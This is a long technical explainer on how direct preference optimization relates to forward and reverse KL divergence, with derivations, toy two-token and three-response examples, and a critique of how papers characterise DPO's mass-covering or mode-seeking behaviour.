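# Forward and reverse KL in direct preference optimization, and methods that fit the reward-tilted policy directly

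## What do preference methods fit, and what are the two directions of KL divergence?

Preference optimization is a stage of language model training in which a developer takes a model that already writes fluent answers, collects pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other, and adjusts the model to make the preferred kind of answer more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), does this with a single classification loss on the pairs.

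The theory behind DPO defines an ideal model for any given reward, but real training usually stops short of it. The trained model can give some probability to every good answer but also to bad ones, or it can put nearly all its probability on a few good answers and miss the others. Which happens depends partly on how the training method measures the gap between the model and the ideal. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions because it is not symmetric.

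### Policies, preference pairs and rewards

In this literature, a language model is a policy π(y|x), which gives the probability of a response y to a prompt x. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so π(y|x) is the product of the next-token probabilities over the response. The reference policy π_ref is the model before preference training, usually after supervised fine-tuning on good answers. The policy being trained is π_θ, where θ denotes its adjustable weights.

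A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, the chosen one y_w and the rejected one y_l. In the standard procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the supervised model writes both responses and a human labeler picks the better. To turn such choices into numbers, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which every response has a hidden reward r(x,y) and

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

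If one response's reward is 1 higher than another's, labelers prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it is 3 higher, about 95% of the time. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them. Comparisons therefore can't determine the absolute level of the reward.

Before DPO, the usual method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model, a network that outputs r(x,y), by minimizing −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over the pairs. They then train the policy to maximize

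J(π_θ) = E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over prompts from the dataset and responses from π_θ. The KL term is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). The coefficient β sets the price of moving away from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for charging it: the reward model is accurate only near the responses it learned from, and without the penalty the policy could collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

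### The reward-tilted target

The best possible policy for J has a closed form. Fix one prompt and drop x from the notation. Writing out both terms of J as sums over responses gives

J(π) = Σ π(y)·[r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))] = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β)) ).

The denominator in the last logarithm is nearly a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to 1. Dividing it by its sum, Z = Σ π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β), produces the reward-tilted target:

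π*(y) = π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

Putting π* back into the expression for J leaves

J(π) = −β·KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z.

Since Z does not depend on π, maximizing J is the same as minimizing KL(π ‖ π*). That divergence is never negative and equals zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique best policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a belief update, with π_ref as the prior and e^(r/β) as the evidence. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that the identity also holds for any restricted class of policies. Among the policies a network can represent, the one with the highest J therefore has the smallest KL(π ‖ π*).

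The odds between two responses show what kind of distribution the target is:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · e^((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

With β = 0.1, the default in the DPO paper, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. With β = 0.5, which the same paper used for summarization, the factor is 7.4. If two responses have equal rewards, the target keeps the reference's odds between them for any β. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude that common settings, such as a small β or equal rewards for all correct answers, tend to define a target with a single peak. A policy that fits such a target perfectly will show little variety, whichever method was used to fit it.

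### From the target to the DPO loss

DPO runs the formula for π* backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, far too many to enumerate. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference β log Z(x) cancels. The probability that y_w beats y_l becomes an expression in π* and π_ref alone. Rafailov and colleagues then put the trainable policy π_θ in the place of π* and fit it to the labels by maximum likelihood:

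L_DPO = −E log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

The quantity log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) is the log-ratio of a response. Multiplied by β, it serves as an implicit reward, and the difference inside σ is the margin between the chosen and the rejected response. Training needs no separate reward model and draws no samples from the policy. Each update pushes toward a higher log-probability for y_w and a lower one for y_l, with a weight of σ(−margin), which is one half at the start, when π_θ = π_ref, and about 0.05 once the margin reaches 3. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a summarizer with a simpler loss that lacked this weight, the model produced long strings of one repeated word. Even with the weight, y_w can become less probable, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, and that difference still grows if y_l loses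 proportionally more probability. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a well-known problem with DPO, in which the probabilities of all the responses, including the preferred ones, tend to fall during training.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that if π_ref gives every response nonzero probability, every reward function is equivalent to one of the form β log(π/π_ref). Two reward functions are equivalent here if their difference depends only on the prompt. The proof allows π to be any distribution, but a neural network can't represent every distribution.

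DPO replaces π* with π_θ in the formula that links preferences to log-ratios. That formula holds for π*, whereas the identity for J holds for every policy. If π_θ can represent π* and the comparisons are plentiful and varied enough, minimizing the DPO loss and maximizing J give the same policy. Otherwise, the derivation doesn't guarantee that the policy with the lowest DPO loss also has the highest J. In *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue that the two policies generally differ, because in their analysis DPO fits π* in the opposite direction of KL from reinforcement learning.

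### The two directions

For one prompt, the two divergences between the target and the policy are

forward KL: KL(π* ‖ π_θ) = Σ π*(y) log(π*(y)/π_θ(y)),

reverse KL: KL(π_θ ‖ π*) = Σ π_θ(y) log(π_θ(y)/π*(y)).

*On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) notes that the names "forward" and "reverse" presuppose that one distribution stays fixed while training changes the other. The two divergences differ in which distribution the mismatch is averaged over. Forward KL averages over responses drawn from the target, so a response that is likely under the target but rare under the policy adds a large penalty, which becomes infinite if the policy's probability falls to zero. A policy that minimizes forward KL therefore has to give some probability to every region where the target has some, which is called mass-covering behavior. Reverse KL averages over the policy's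 own responses. *FlowCPO* (2026), a paper on preference training for image-style generative models, notes that target regions the policy rarely samples then contribute little. A response that the policy produces often but that is rare under the target adds a large penalty. Minimizing reverse KL therefore tends to be mode-seeking, meaning that the policy concentrates on one or a few peaks of the target.

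The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that supervised fine-tuning minimizes a forward KL whose target is the distribution behind the training texts, and that optimizing the regularized objective J minimizes a reverse KL.

When the policy can represent the target, the two directions have the same minimum, because each divergence is zero exactly when π_θ = π*. *SelecTKD* (2025), a paper on distillation (training a small model to imitate the output probabilities of a larger one), makes the same argument from the gradients, which are zero at that point in both directions. If the final models differ, the cause must therefore be a family of policies too limited to contain the target, too little data, or training that stops early or gets stuck. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) states that sufficient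 capacity and exact optimization are rare in the distillation of language models.

### A two-token example

Limited capacity is the easiest of these causes to work through by hand. Suppose a response consists of two tokens, each 0 or 1, and the reference gives each of the four responses probability 0.25. The reward is 1 when the tokens match and 0 when they differ, and β is 1/ln 49, or about 0.257. The target formula then gives 0.49 to each of 00 and 11, and 0.01 to each of 01 and 10. Suppose also that the policy must choose its two tokens independently. Such a policy cannot produce both 00 and 11 often while avoiding 01 and 10.

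An independent policy minimizes forward KL by matching the target's frequencies for each token. Under the target, each token equals 1 with probability 0.5, so the best forward fit is uniform over the four responses. For reverse KL, let each token equal 1 with probability q. Setting the derivative to zero gives ln((1−q)/q) = (1−2q)·ln 49. Reverse KL is smallest at q ≈ 0.024 and, by symmetry, at q ≈ 0.976. The equation also holds at q = 0.5, but that is not a minimum.

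| | Target | Forward fit | Reverse fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 00 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.953 |
| Probability of 11 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.0006 |
| Probability of 01 and 10 together | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.047 |
| Forward KL (nats) | 0 | 0.60 | 2.96 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | 0 | 1.27 | 0.67 |
| Regularized reward J | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

Half of the forward fit's responses are bad. The forward fit is identical to the reference policy, so training in this direction would have achieved nothing. Only 4.7% of the reverse fit's responses are bad, but 11, which should be as likely as 00, has almost no probability. This low probability accounts for nearly all of the reverse fit's forward KL and almost none of its reverse KL. The last row of the table follows from the identity for J. Reinforcement learning on this reward would choose the concentrated policy, because 0.66 is the maximum for independent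 tokens.

A real language model can make its second token depend on its first, so it would solve this toy problem exactly. Dymetman gives a reason to think that real models still face a similar restriction. For some standard language models and quite simple correctness checks, no model that writes token by token can match the original model's distribution over the outputs that pass the check.

He also computes a somewhat larger example, in which responses are three tokens long, each token has three possible values, and a response is valid if its first and last tokens match. The policy's last token may depend only on the middle one. The base model produces valid sequences about 35% of the time, and the ideal is the base model restricted to the nine valid sequences. The best forward-KL fit to that ideal reaches only 39% validity. Maximizing J instead puts 97% of the probability on three sequences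 (000, 111 and 222) at β = 0.2, and 97% on 000 alone at β = 0.1. Dymetman stresses that the general tendency toward collapse is a qualitative prediction with no formal guarantee.

When Dymetman removed the restriction, so that the policy could represent the ideal, gradient training from the base model still collapsed at small β, so optimization alone was enough to cause the failure. The gradients suggest why a policy that has lost an answer may not recover it. Suppose a policy that can assign any probabilities to the four two-token responses gives, partway through training, 0.979 to 00, 0.001 to 11 and 0.01 to each mismatch. The forward-KL gradient on a response's score (logit) is the policy's probability minus the target's, which is −0.489 for 11. The reverse-KL gradient has the policy's own probability as a factor and is about −0.007, some seventy times weaker. Given exact gradients and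 enough steps, both would restore 11 to 0.49. But if a training run estimates the reverse gradient from a few hundred samples of the policy, 11 may never appear among them.

Finite data also limits the forward direction, but differently. Forward KL averages over responses from π*, which nobody can sample from directly. In practice, a method has to reweight responses from another source, usually the reference model or a fixed dataset, so good answers missing from that source get no weight.

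### Three uses of KL

Papers on preference training apply KL to three different comparisons, and an intuition that is sound for one can be wrong for another.

The penalty in J compares the policy with the reference and helps determine the target. Some researchers replace the usual KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) with KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ). GX-Chen and colleagues show that this changes the optimal distribution and does not amount to mass-covering training: the resulting gradient is not the gradient of a forward KL, and the new optimum need not cover many modes. A Lagrange multiplier gives this optimum as β·π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the two-token example, the probability is about 0.44 for each good response and 0.056 for each bad one, so 11% of the optimal policy's output would be bad, compared with 2% under the usual penalty. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026)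 compares the two penalties on mathematical reasoning with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, and finds that KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) works better. This finding is about which target suits the task, and leaves open which direction of KL to use when fitting a given target.

The fit compares the policy with the target π*, and the direction of this comparison has the consequences shown in the two-token example. The target is the same whichever direction a method uses for the fit. For instance, DPO takes its target from the ordinary penalty KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), which is a reverse KL, but that alone does not determine whether the DPO loss fits the target in the forward or the reverse direction.

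The last use is a divergence over a small candidate set. Because Z and the sum over all responses are out of reach, many methods take K responses to one prompt and compare two distributions over just those K. One comes from the rewards and one from the policy:

w_i = e^(r_i/β_r) / Σ_j e^(r_j/β_r) and p_i = e^(β_π·ℓ_i) / Σ_j e^(β_π·ℓ_j),

where ℓ_i is the log-ratio of response i and the two temperatures multiply to β. Ji and colleagues minimize KL(p ‖ w). Chen and colleagues minimize the cross-entropy −Σ w_i log p_i, which equals KL(w ‖ p) plus a term that the policy cannot affect. These are reverse and forward divergences over a handful of responses, and they can differ a great deal from the divergences over all responses.

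The two-token policies illustrate the gap, with β_r = β and β_π = 1. The concentrated policy gives 11 almost no probability. When the candidates are 00 and 01, the target shares under the rewards are 0.98 and 0.02, the policy's shares are 0.976 and 0.024, and the forward divergence is about 0.0004 nats. When the candidates are 00 and 11, the target shares are equal, the policy's shares are 0.9994 and 0.0006, and the divergence is about 3 nats. The uniform policy matches the target exactly on 00 and 11, but its divergence on 00 and 01 is 0.6 nats. If 11 never appears in the dataset, neither loss receives any information about that answer.

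## In what sense does DPO minimize a forward KL divergence?

The claim that DPO minimizes a forward KL divergence can refer to either of two results. The first is an identity about preference labels, which holds for ordinary DPO on pairs. The second is a theorem by Ji and colleagues about whole responses, which holds for a modified loss in the limit of infinitely many responses per prompt. The prediction that DPO will be mass-covering depends on the theorem.

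### A divergence between labels

Take one prompt and two responses, y₁ and y₂, with log-ratios ℓ₁ and ℓ₂. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeler prefers y₁ with probability p = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)). The policy implies its own value for this probability, q = σ(βℓ₁ − βℓ₂). The DPO loss is −log q if y₁ wins and −log(1 − q) if y₂ wins, so its average over the labeler's choice is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = KL(p ‖ q) + H(p).

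Here KL(p ‖ q) compares two distributions over two outcomes, "y₁ wins" and "y₂ wins", and H(p) is the entropy of the labeler's choice, which the policy can't affect. Up to a constant, the expected DPO loss is therefore a KL divergence with the true distribution as its first argument, averaged over the pairs in the dataset. The same is true of the expected loss of any classifier fitted by maximum likelihood. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove a version that weights each pair in proportion to how often labelers compared it. They call the divergence a "reverse-KL", but its first argument is the true distribution, so it is a forward KL as defined above.

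We can infer little about mass-covering from this identity, because a distribution over two outcomes has no separate regions for a policy to cover or miss. The forward direction only keeps q away from 0 and 1 when labelers disagree.

A good fit to the labels does not guarantee a good fit to the target either. Gopalan and colleagues demonstrate this with three responses, here called A, B and C, whose rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference is uniform (θ = 0). Suppose almost all the comparisons are between A and C. Labelers usually prefer A, so DPO raises θ, which lowers the probability of B, the best response. With β = 1 and no other comparisons, the minimum is at θ = 1. The label divergence on the data is then exactly zero, but B's probability has fallen from 0.333 to 0.090, the expected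 reward has fallen from 1.00 to 0.85, and KL(π* ‖ π_θ) has risen from 0.27 to 1.00 nats.

Better coverage of the pairs doesn't entirely remove the problem. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) constructs a DPO policy whose implicit reward is correct for every response except a rare one, where it is too high by n. The mean squared error of the implicit reward is 1/n², but KL(π_ref ‖ π_DPO) grows roughly like n/β. For example, suppose all responses are equally good, so that the target is the reference itself, and let β = 0.1, n = 10 and the rare response's reference probability be 1 in 10,000. Averaged over pairs from the reference, the label divergence is about 0.0009 nats. The forward KL over responses is about 91 nats, because the policy puts nearly all its probability on the rare response. Gopalan and colleagues caution that it is unclear whether DPO training would output such a policy.

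### From two responses to infinitely many

Ji and colleagues connect DPO to the target by enlarging the comparison. They draw K responses from the reference policy and use the two distributions over a candidate set introduced earlier: the reward shares w_i, proportional to e^(r_i/β_r), and the policy shares p_i, proportional to e^(β_π·ℓ_i). Their generalized DPO loss is the cross-entropy

L_K = −E Σ w_i log p_i.

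With K = 2 and β_r = 1, w₁ is the Bradley-Terry probability that y₁ wins, so L₂ is exactly the expected DPO loss on pairs from the reference. By the paper's Theorem 3.3, the gradient of L_K converges to that of a forward KL over all responses as K grows.

The derivation is shortest for β_π = 1 and β_r = β. For one candidate set, the loss splits into two terms:

−Σ w_i log p_i = −Σ w_i ℓ_i + log Σ e^(ℓ_j).

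In the first term, the denominator of w_i is Σ e^(r_j/β). Since the responses come from π_ref, this sum divided by K approaches the average of e^(r/β) under π_ref, which is Z. The weighted log-ratio therefore approaches

Σ_y π_ref(y)·(e^(r(y)/β)/Z)·ℓ(y) = Σ_y π*(y)·ℓ(y),

an average over the target, although nobody has sampled from the target. Its gradient is the average of ∇log π_θ(y) under π*, because the reference part of the log-ratio is fixed.

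For the second term, note that e^(ℓ_j) = π_θ(y_j)/π_ref(y_j). The gradient of the log-sum is Σ p_j ∇log π_θ(y_j), in which each response counts in proportion to this ratio. Weighting samples from π_ref by π_θ/π_ref turns their average into an average under π_θ, so for large K the gradient approaches

Σ_y π_θ(y)·∇log π_θ(y) = Σ_y ∇π_θ(y) = ∇1 = 0.

Only the first term remains, so the gradient of L_K approaches −Σ_y π*(y)·∇log π_θ(y). This is the gradient of KL(π* ‖ π_θ), because the entropy of π* does not depend on θ.

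The second term of the loss lowers probabilities. For finite K, the full gradient is Σ (p_i − w_i)·∇log π_θ(y_i), so a response loses log-probability when its policy share exceeds its reward share. As K → ∞, the p_i terms sum to zero, and poor responses become less probable only because the good ones are rising and the probabilities must sum to 1. At K = 2, the terms don't cancel, and the push against the rejected response has the same weight, σ(−margin), as the push toward the chosen one. A policy trained on pairs therefore doesn't follow the gradient in the theorem, though the effect of this over a long training run is a separate question.

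The three-response example shows roughly how much K matters. With β = 1, DPO's temperatures match those in the derivation, so the DPO rows below differ only in which responses are compared and how many are compared at a time.

| Fit | θ | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL(π* ‖ π_θ), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | none | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 1.58 | 0 |
| Reference | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
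| DPO, only A and C compared | 1.00 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| DPO, pairs from the reference | −0.43 | 0.205 | 0.481 | 0.314 | 1.17 | 0.147 |
| L_K with K = 4 | −0.57 | 0.170 | 0.530 | 0.300 | 1.23 | 0.132 |
| L_K as K → ∞ (forward KL) | −0.68 | 0.146 | 0.566 | 0.288 | 1.28 | 0.129 |
| Reverse KL | −1.00 | 0.091 | 0.664 | 0.245 | 1.42 | 0.154 |

When the pairs are sampled from the reference policy, DPO is already fairly close to the forward fit, and using four candidates instead of two brings it closer. The source of the pairs matters much more here than the number of candidates. In the two-token example, pairwise DPO with every pair equally common exactly matches the uniform forward fit, but only because the example is symmetric. Gopalan and colleagues similarly object that an earlier example, in which DPO stays at the reference policy, relies on a symmetric reward.

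### What the theorem assumes

Ordinary DPO uses two responses per prompt, but the theorem requires enough responses for a sample from the reference to represent the target, which can be a very large number. Suppose β = 0.1, and one response has a reward 1 higher than all the others but a reference probability of only 1 in 10,000. Its probability under the target is about 69%, but only about one in 5,000 pairs sampled from the reference would contain it, and about one in 1,250 sets of eight. Ji and colleagues used K = 4 and K = 8 in their experiments.

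The responses must also come from π_ref. If they come from another distribution μ, the same derivation gives a different divergence, between μ·e^(r/β) and μ·π_θ/π_ref, each rescaled to sum to 1. This divergence is still zero when π_θ = π*, but for an imperfect policy, mismatches count most where μ puts most of its probability, and the downward push no longer averages to zero. Preference datasets often contain responses from models other than the one being trained. When no separate fine-tuning data exist, Ji and colleagues first fine-tune the reference on the chosen responses, which reduces the difference between π_ref and μ but doesn't remove it.

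L_K uses soft labels, the full shares w_i, whereas a DPO dataset records only which response won. This difference is less of an obstacle than it seems, because if labelers follow the Bradley-Terry model and β_r = 1, the recorded wins match the shares on average. Enough independent comparisons can therefore substitute for soft labels. With only one label per pair, as is common, the data don't directly show how close the choice was.

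The temperatures raise a further difficulty. DPO corresponds to β_r = 1 and β_π = β, while the derivation above used β_r = β and β_π = 1. For general temperatures, the theorem's limit is KL(π*_r ‖ π̃_θ), where

π*_r ∝ π_ref·e^(r/β_r) and π̃_θ ∝ π_θ^(β_π)·π_ref^(1−β_π).

The second of these is a tempered policy, a blend of the trained policy and the reference. With DPO's temperatures and β = 0.1, if the trained policy raises one response's probability relative to another's by a factor of 22,000, the blend raises it by a factor of only 2.7. The target is softened to match. A perfect fit still gives π_θ = π*. When the fit is imperfect, however, training minimizes a divergence between two softened distributions, and that divergence may rank policies differently from KL(π* ‖ π_θ).

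The cancellation also fails. The limiting gradient is β_π times the difference between the average of ∇log π_θ under π̃_θ and its average under π*_r. The first average is zero when π̃_θ and π_θ are the same distribution, but generally not when they differ. DPO at its usual temperatures therefore keeps a downward push even with infinitely many responses. Ji and colleagues set β_π = 1 when discussing how DPO behaves, and remark that the results hold for general settings. The theorem stated with the tempered policy does hold generally, but the simple form KL(π* ‖ π_θ) holds only when β_π = 1.

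### Can a language model represent the target?

Even where the theorem applies, the direction of KL affects the final policy only if the policy cannot fit its target exactly. Ji and colleagues argue that language models cannot, because they are autoregressive, meaning they generate one token at a time.

An autoregressive model outputs a normalized distribution over the next token at every step, and, as *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) explains, this makes the distribution over whole sequences normalized too. The target π* is an energy-based model, which scores finished responses and is normalized only by the sum Z. To sample from π* token by token, a model would need

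π*(next token | prefix) = π_ref(next token | prefix) · V(prefix + token)/V(prefix),

where V is the average of e^(r/β) over all the ways in which the reference might complete the text so far. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* makes the general point that exact next-token probabilities require a sum over everything that could follow, and that an autoregressive model replaces them with learned approximations. If the reward depends on whether a long calculation comes out right, the policy has to know at the first token how often each opening will lead to a correct ending.

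Ji and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Lin and colleagues, which uses computational complexity theory to prove that some energy-based distributions have a set of possible sequences, or a ranking of sequences, that no autoregressive model can match. Ji and colleagues add that a reward model is intuitively more flexible than a generator because it only has to judge a finished text. These arguments and Dymetman's correctness checks make it unsafe to assume an exact fit. But the 2021 result applies to some energy-based distributions, and doesn't establish that a reward model trained on human preferences defines one of them. And when β is large, the target is close to the reference, which the policy can represent exactly, so the best forward fit must also be close to the target.

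The argument is even weaker about what the misfit would look like. Ji and colleagues illustrate it with a single-peaked curve fitted to a target with several peaks, where the forward fit puts much of its mass between them. But a language model can represent several peaks. It can begin one answer with "Yes" and another with "No", continue each sensibly, and give almost no probability to mixtures of the two. A more likely failure is that it chooses openings in the right proportions but can't finish some of them well. A forward fit would allow this, much as the independent policy in the two-token example allowed mismatched tokens. How often this happens in practice, if at all, is an empirical question that the complexity result doesn't settle.

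### The density plot

Ji and colleagues' most direct evidence is a plot of what DPO learned. They trained GPT-2 large, a small model from 2019, to continue movie reviews with positive sentiment, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. For the prompt "This Fox spectacle was a big hit when released in", they sampled 256 continuations from the reference policy and computed the ratio π_θ/π_ref for each. They rescaled the ratios to average 1 over the sample, smoothed them, and plotted them against the continuations' log-probability under the reference. They drew the same curve for the optimal policy and for a model trained with their own reverse-KL method. Their model follows the optimal curve closely where the reference probability is high, whereas DPO gives too much weight to continuations that are unlikely under the reference. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the mean-seeking tendency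 of forward KL, and they report similar curves for more prompts from the same dataset in an appendix.

The curves suggest that DPO fitted this target less well, but they are poor evidence for the explanation. The plotted model learned from pairs, so the limit in the theorem doesn't describe its training. The horizontal axis is reference probability, and two very different reviews can have the same value, so the plot can't show whether DPO put mass between the modes of the target. All 256 continuations come from the reference, so responses the reference rarely writes are probably missing, even if DPO produces them often. Rescaling makes this problem worse. If DPO had moved 90% of its probability to responses unlike any in the sample, the ratios would average about 0.1 before rescaling, and rescaling would make every point on its curve ten times too high. A policy that had concentrated outside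 the sample could therefore look like one that spreads too widely within it.

### How later papers describe the result

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, extend the claim to image generators. They state without qualification that DPO "optimizes a forward KL divergence" and attribute blurry or diluted images to this. They mention many samples from the reference policy in their informal theorem, but the requirement that K go to infinity appears only in the appendix. The theorem also covers the whole chain of denoising steps by which a diffusion model turns noise into an image, while practical training uses a loss on single steps.

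They support the claim with a small two-dimensional experiment. They pretrained a diffusion model on points around (3, 3), then trained it to prefer points from two clusters, at (4.3, 4.3) and (1.8, 1.8) in a 6:4 ratio, over points around (4.5, 0.8). DPO moved away from the bad region and spread its samples rather evenly, while their reverse-KL method concentrated on the larger cluster. However, the training points came from the clusters themselves and not from the pretrained model, so the theorem's conditions don't hold and it can't explain the spread.

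In a related approach, *ADPO* (2025) uses a forward KL over a group of candidates as its loss. It justifies this choice by arguing that forward KL is mode-covering and so more robust to noisy labels. That description is fair for the candidates in the group but, as the two-token policies showed, need not hold over all responses.

Other papers give DPO the opposite label. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes standard DPO as using reverse KL, which it says favors concentrating on a few high-reward responses. That reverse KL is the penalty KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), not the fit to the target. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) starts from the same penalty but warns that fitting with reverse KL can fail to seek the target's modes. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) swaps the names, calling the KL averaged over the policy's own responses the forward KL.

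## Why can DPO concentrate probability if its loss is a forward KL?

The forward-KL theorem applies to a version of DPO that compares a great many responses to each prompt. With ordinary pairs, the loss constrains only the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, and very different policies can have the same ratios. The individual gradient steps and how the network generalizes from them determine which of these policies a training run reaches. Both can move probability onto answers the model already favored.

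### The gradient and its two parts

If m is the margin of a pair, the gradient of the DPO loss that Rafailov and colleagues derive is

∇L_DPO = −β·E[ σ(−m)·( ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) ) ].

The push away from the rejected response, called the negative gradient, has the same weight, β·σ(−m), as the push toward the chosen one.

Suppose that the policy has a separate adjustable score for every response and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates them and divides by the sum. A unit step toward y_w adds 1 − π(y_w) to its score and subtracts π(y) from the score of every other response y. A unit step away from y_l subtracts 1 − π(y_l) from its score and adds π(y) to the score of every other response y, so among those other responses, the scores of the most probable ones rise the most.

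The push toward y_w shrinks to zero as π(y_w) approaches 1, but the push away from y_l stays at full strength as π(y_l) approaches 0, except as reduced by the weight σ(−m). *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a paper on models that take both images and text, argues that this weight often doesn't reduce the push enough when the rejected response is an "easy negative", for which the loss is already small.

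### Only the margin counts

Take a prompt with four possible responses, to which the reference gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and a single preference pair in which y₂ beat y₃. Consider two policies:

- 0.439, 0.497, 0.027 and 0.037
- 0.910, 0.050, 0.0027 and 0.037

Both policies make y₂ about 18 times as likely as y₃, so they have the same DPO loss. But under the second policy, the chosen response has lost four fifths of its probability, and y₁ has 91%, even though the data contain no information about y₁.

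The loss on such a pair also has no minimum at any finite margin. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace this to the Bradley-Terry model, which can represent a preference of 100% only with an infinite reward difference. Suppose 80% of labelers would prefer y_w to y_l. With many labels for the pair, the average loss is smallest at m = ln 4, or about 1.39. But a single label always shows a 100% preference for one response, and even three labels would all favor y_w about half the time. The loss on unanimous labels is −log σ(m), which keeps falling as m grows, so the best fit gives y_l a probability of zero, however strongly β penalizes leaving the reference.

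The forward direction of the label divergence doesn't prevent this, because it limits the margin only when labels disagree.

In practice the margin stays finite. The weight σ(−m) shrinks roughly like e^(−m), so in the simplest case the margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, and training eventually stops. Similar pairs with opposite labels also limit the margin if the network treats them alike. But the log-ratios can become large. With β = 0.1, a moderate margin of 1.39 means the odds of y_w over y_l are about a million times their value under the reference.

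Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF suffers less from this because its reward model usually underfits, which keeps the reward differences finite. Their own remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

L_IPO = E[ (ℓ_w − ℓ_l − 1/(2τ))² ],

where ℓ_w and ℓ_l are the two log-ratios and τ plays the part of β. At τ = 0.1 the target difference is 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148. If the difference exceeds 5, the gradient changes sign and brings it back. IPO thus limits the margin, but it still leaves open whether the chosen response rises or the rejected one merely falls faster.

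Whether an unbounded margin concentrates the policy depends on which responses gain the probability that the rejected response loses. The rejected response is only one of a vast number of possible texts, so lowering its probability doesn't by itself concentrate the policy.

### The squeezing effect

The table shows how one unit step affects the four responses when each push acts alone and when both act together. The last column is the log-odds of y₂ over y₃, which grow with the margin.

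| Step | y₁ | y₂ (chosen) | y₃ (rejected) | y₄ | log(y₂/y₃) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.92 |
| Away from y₃ only | 0.725 | 0.213 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 2.07 |
| Toward y₂ only | 0.330 | 0.531 | 0.091 | 0.048 | 1.77 |
| Both | 0.439 | 0.497 | 0.027 | 0.037 | 2.92 |

After the step away from y₃ alone, only y₁ has gained probability. Both y₂ and y₄ have lost probability, although the step did not target them, and the log-odds of the pair have still improved. The same happens even with a very small step, for which a response gains only if its probability exceeds the sum of all the squared probabilities minus the probability of the rejected response. Here that threshold is 0.435 − 0.10 = 0.335, and only y₁ exceeds it. If all four responses were equally likely, the threshold would be zero and the three remaining responses would gain equally.

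Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They prove that a negative step on a softmax always lowers the rejected option and always raises whichever other option was most likely. That other option's score increases the most, so its share of the total has to grow. They also describe two tendencies that are not guaranteed. Squeezing is stronger when the distribution is already peaked, as it usually is in a pretrained model, and it does more damage to the remaining options when the rejected one is unlikely. The four responses show the second tendency. In a step against y₂, which starts at 0.25, about 16% of y₁'s gain comes from responses other than the rejected one, compared with 42% in a step against y₃ and 65% in a step against y₄.

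In the last row of the table, both pushes act on the same softmax, so the terms proportional to π(y) cancel, leaving +1 on the score of y₂ and −1 on the score of y₃. The probability of the chosen response, y₂, nearly doubles, while that of y₁ falls from 0.60 to 0.44. If each complete response has its own score, a DPO step on a pair can never lower the probability of the chosen response, and it leaves the ratios among responses outside the pair unchanged. Squeezing can therefore occur in DPO only if something prevents this cancellation.

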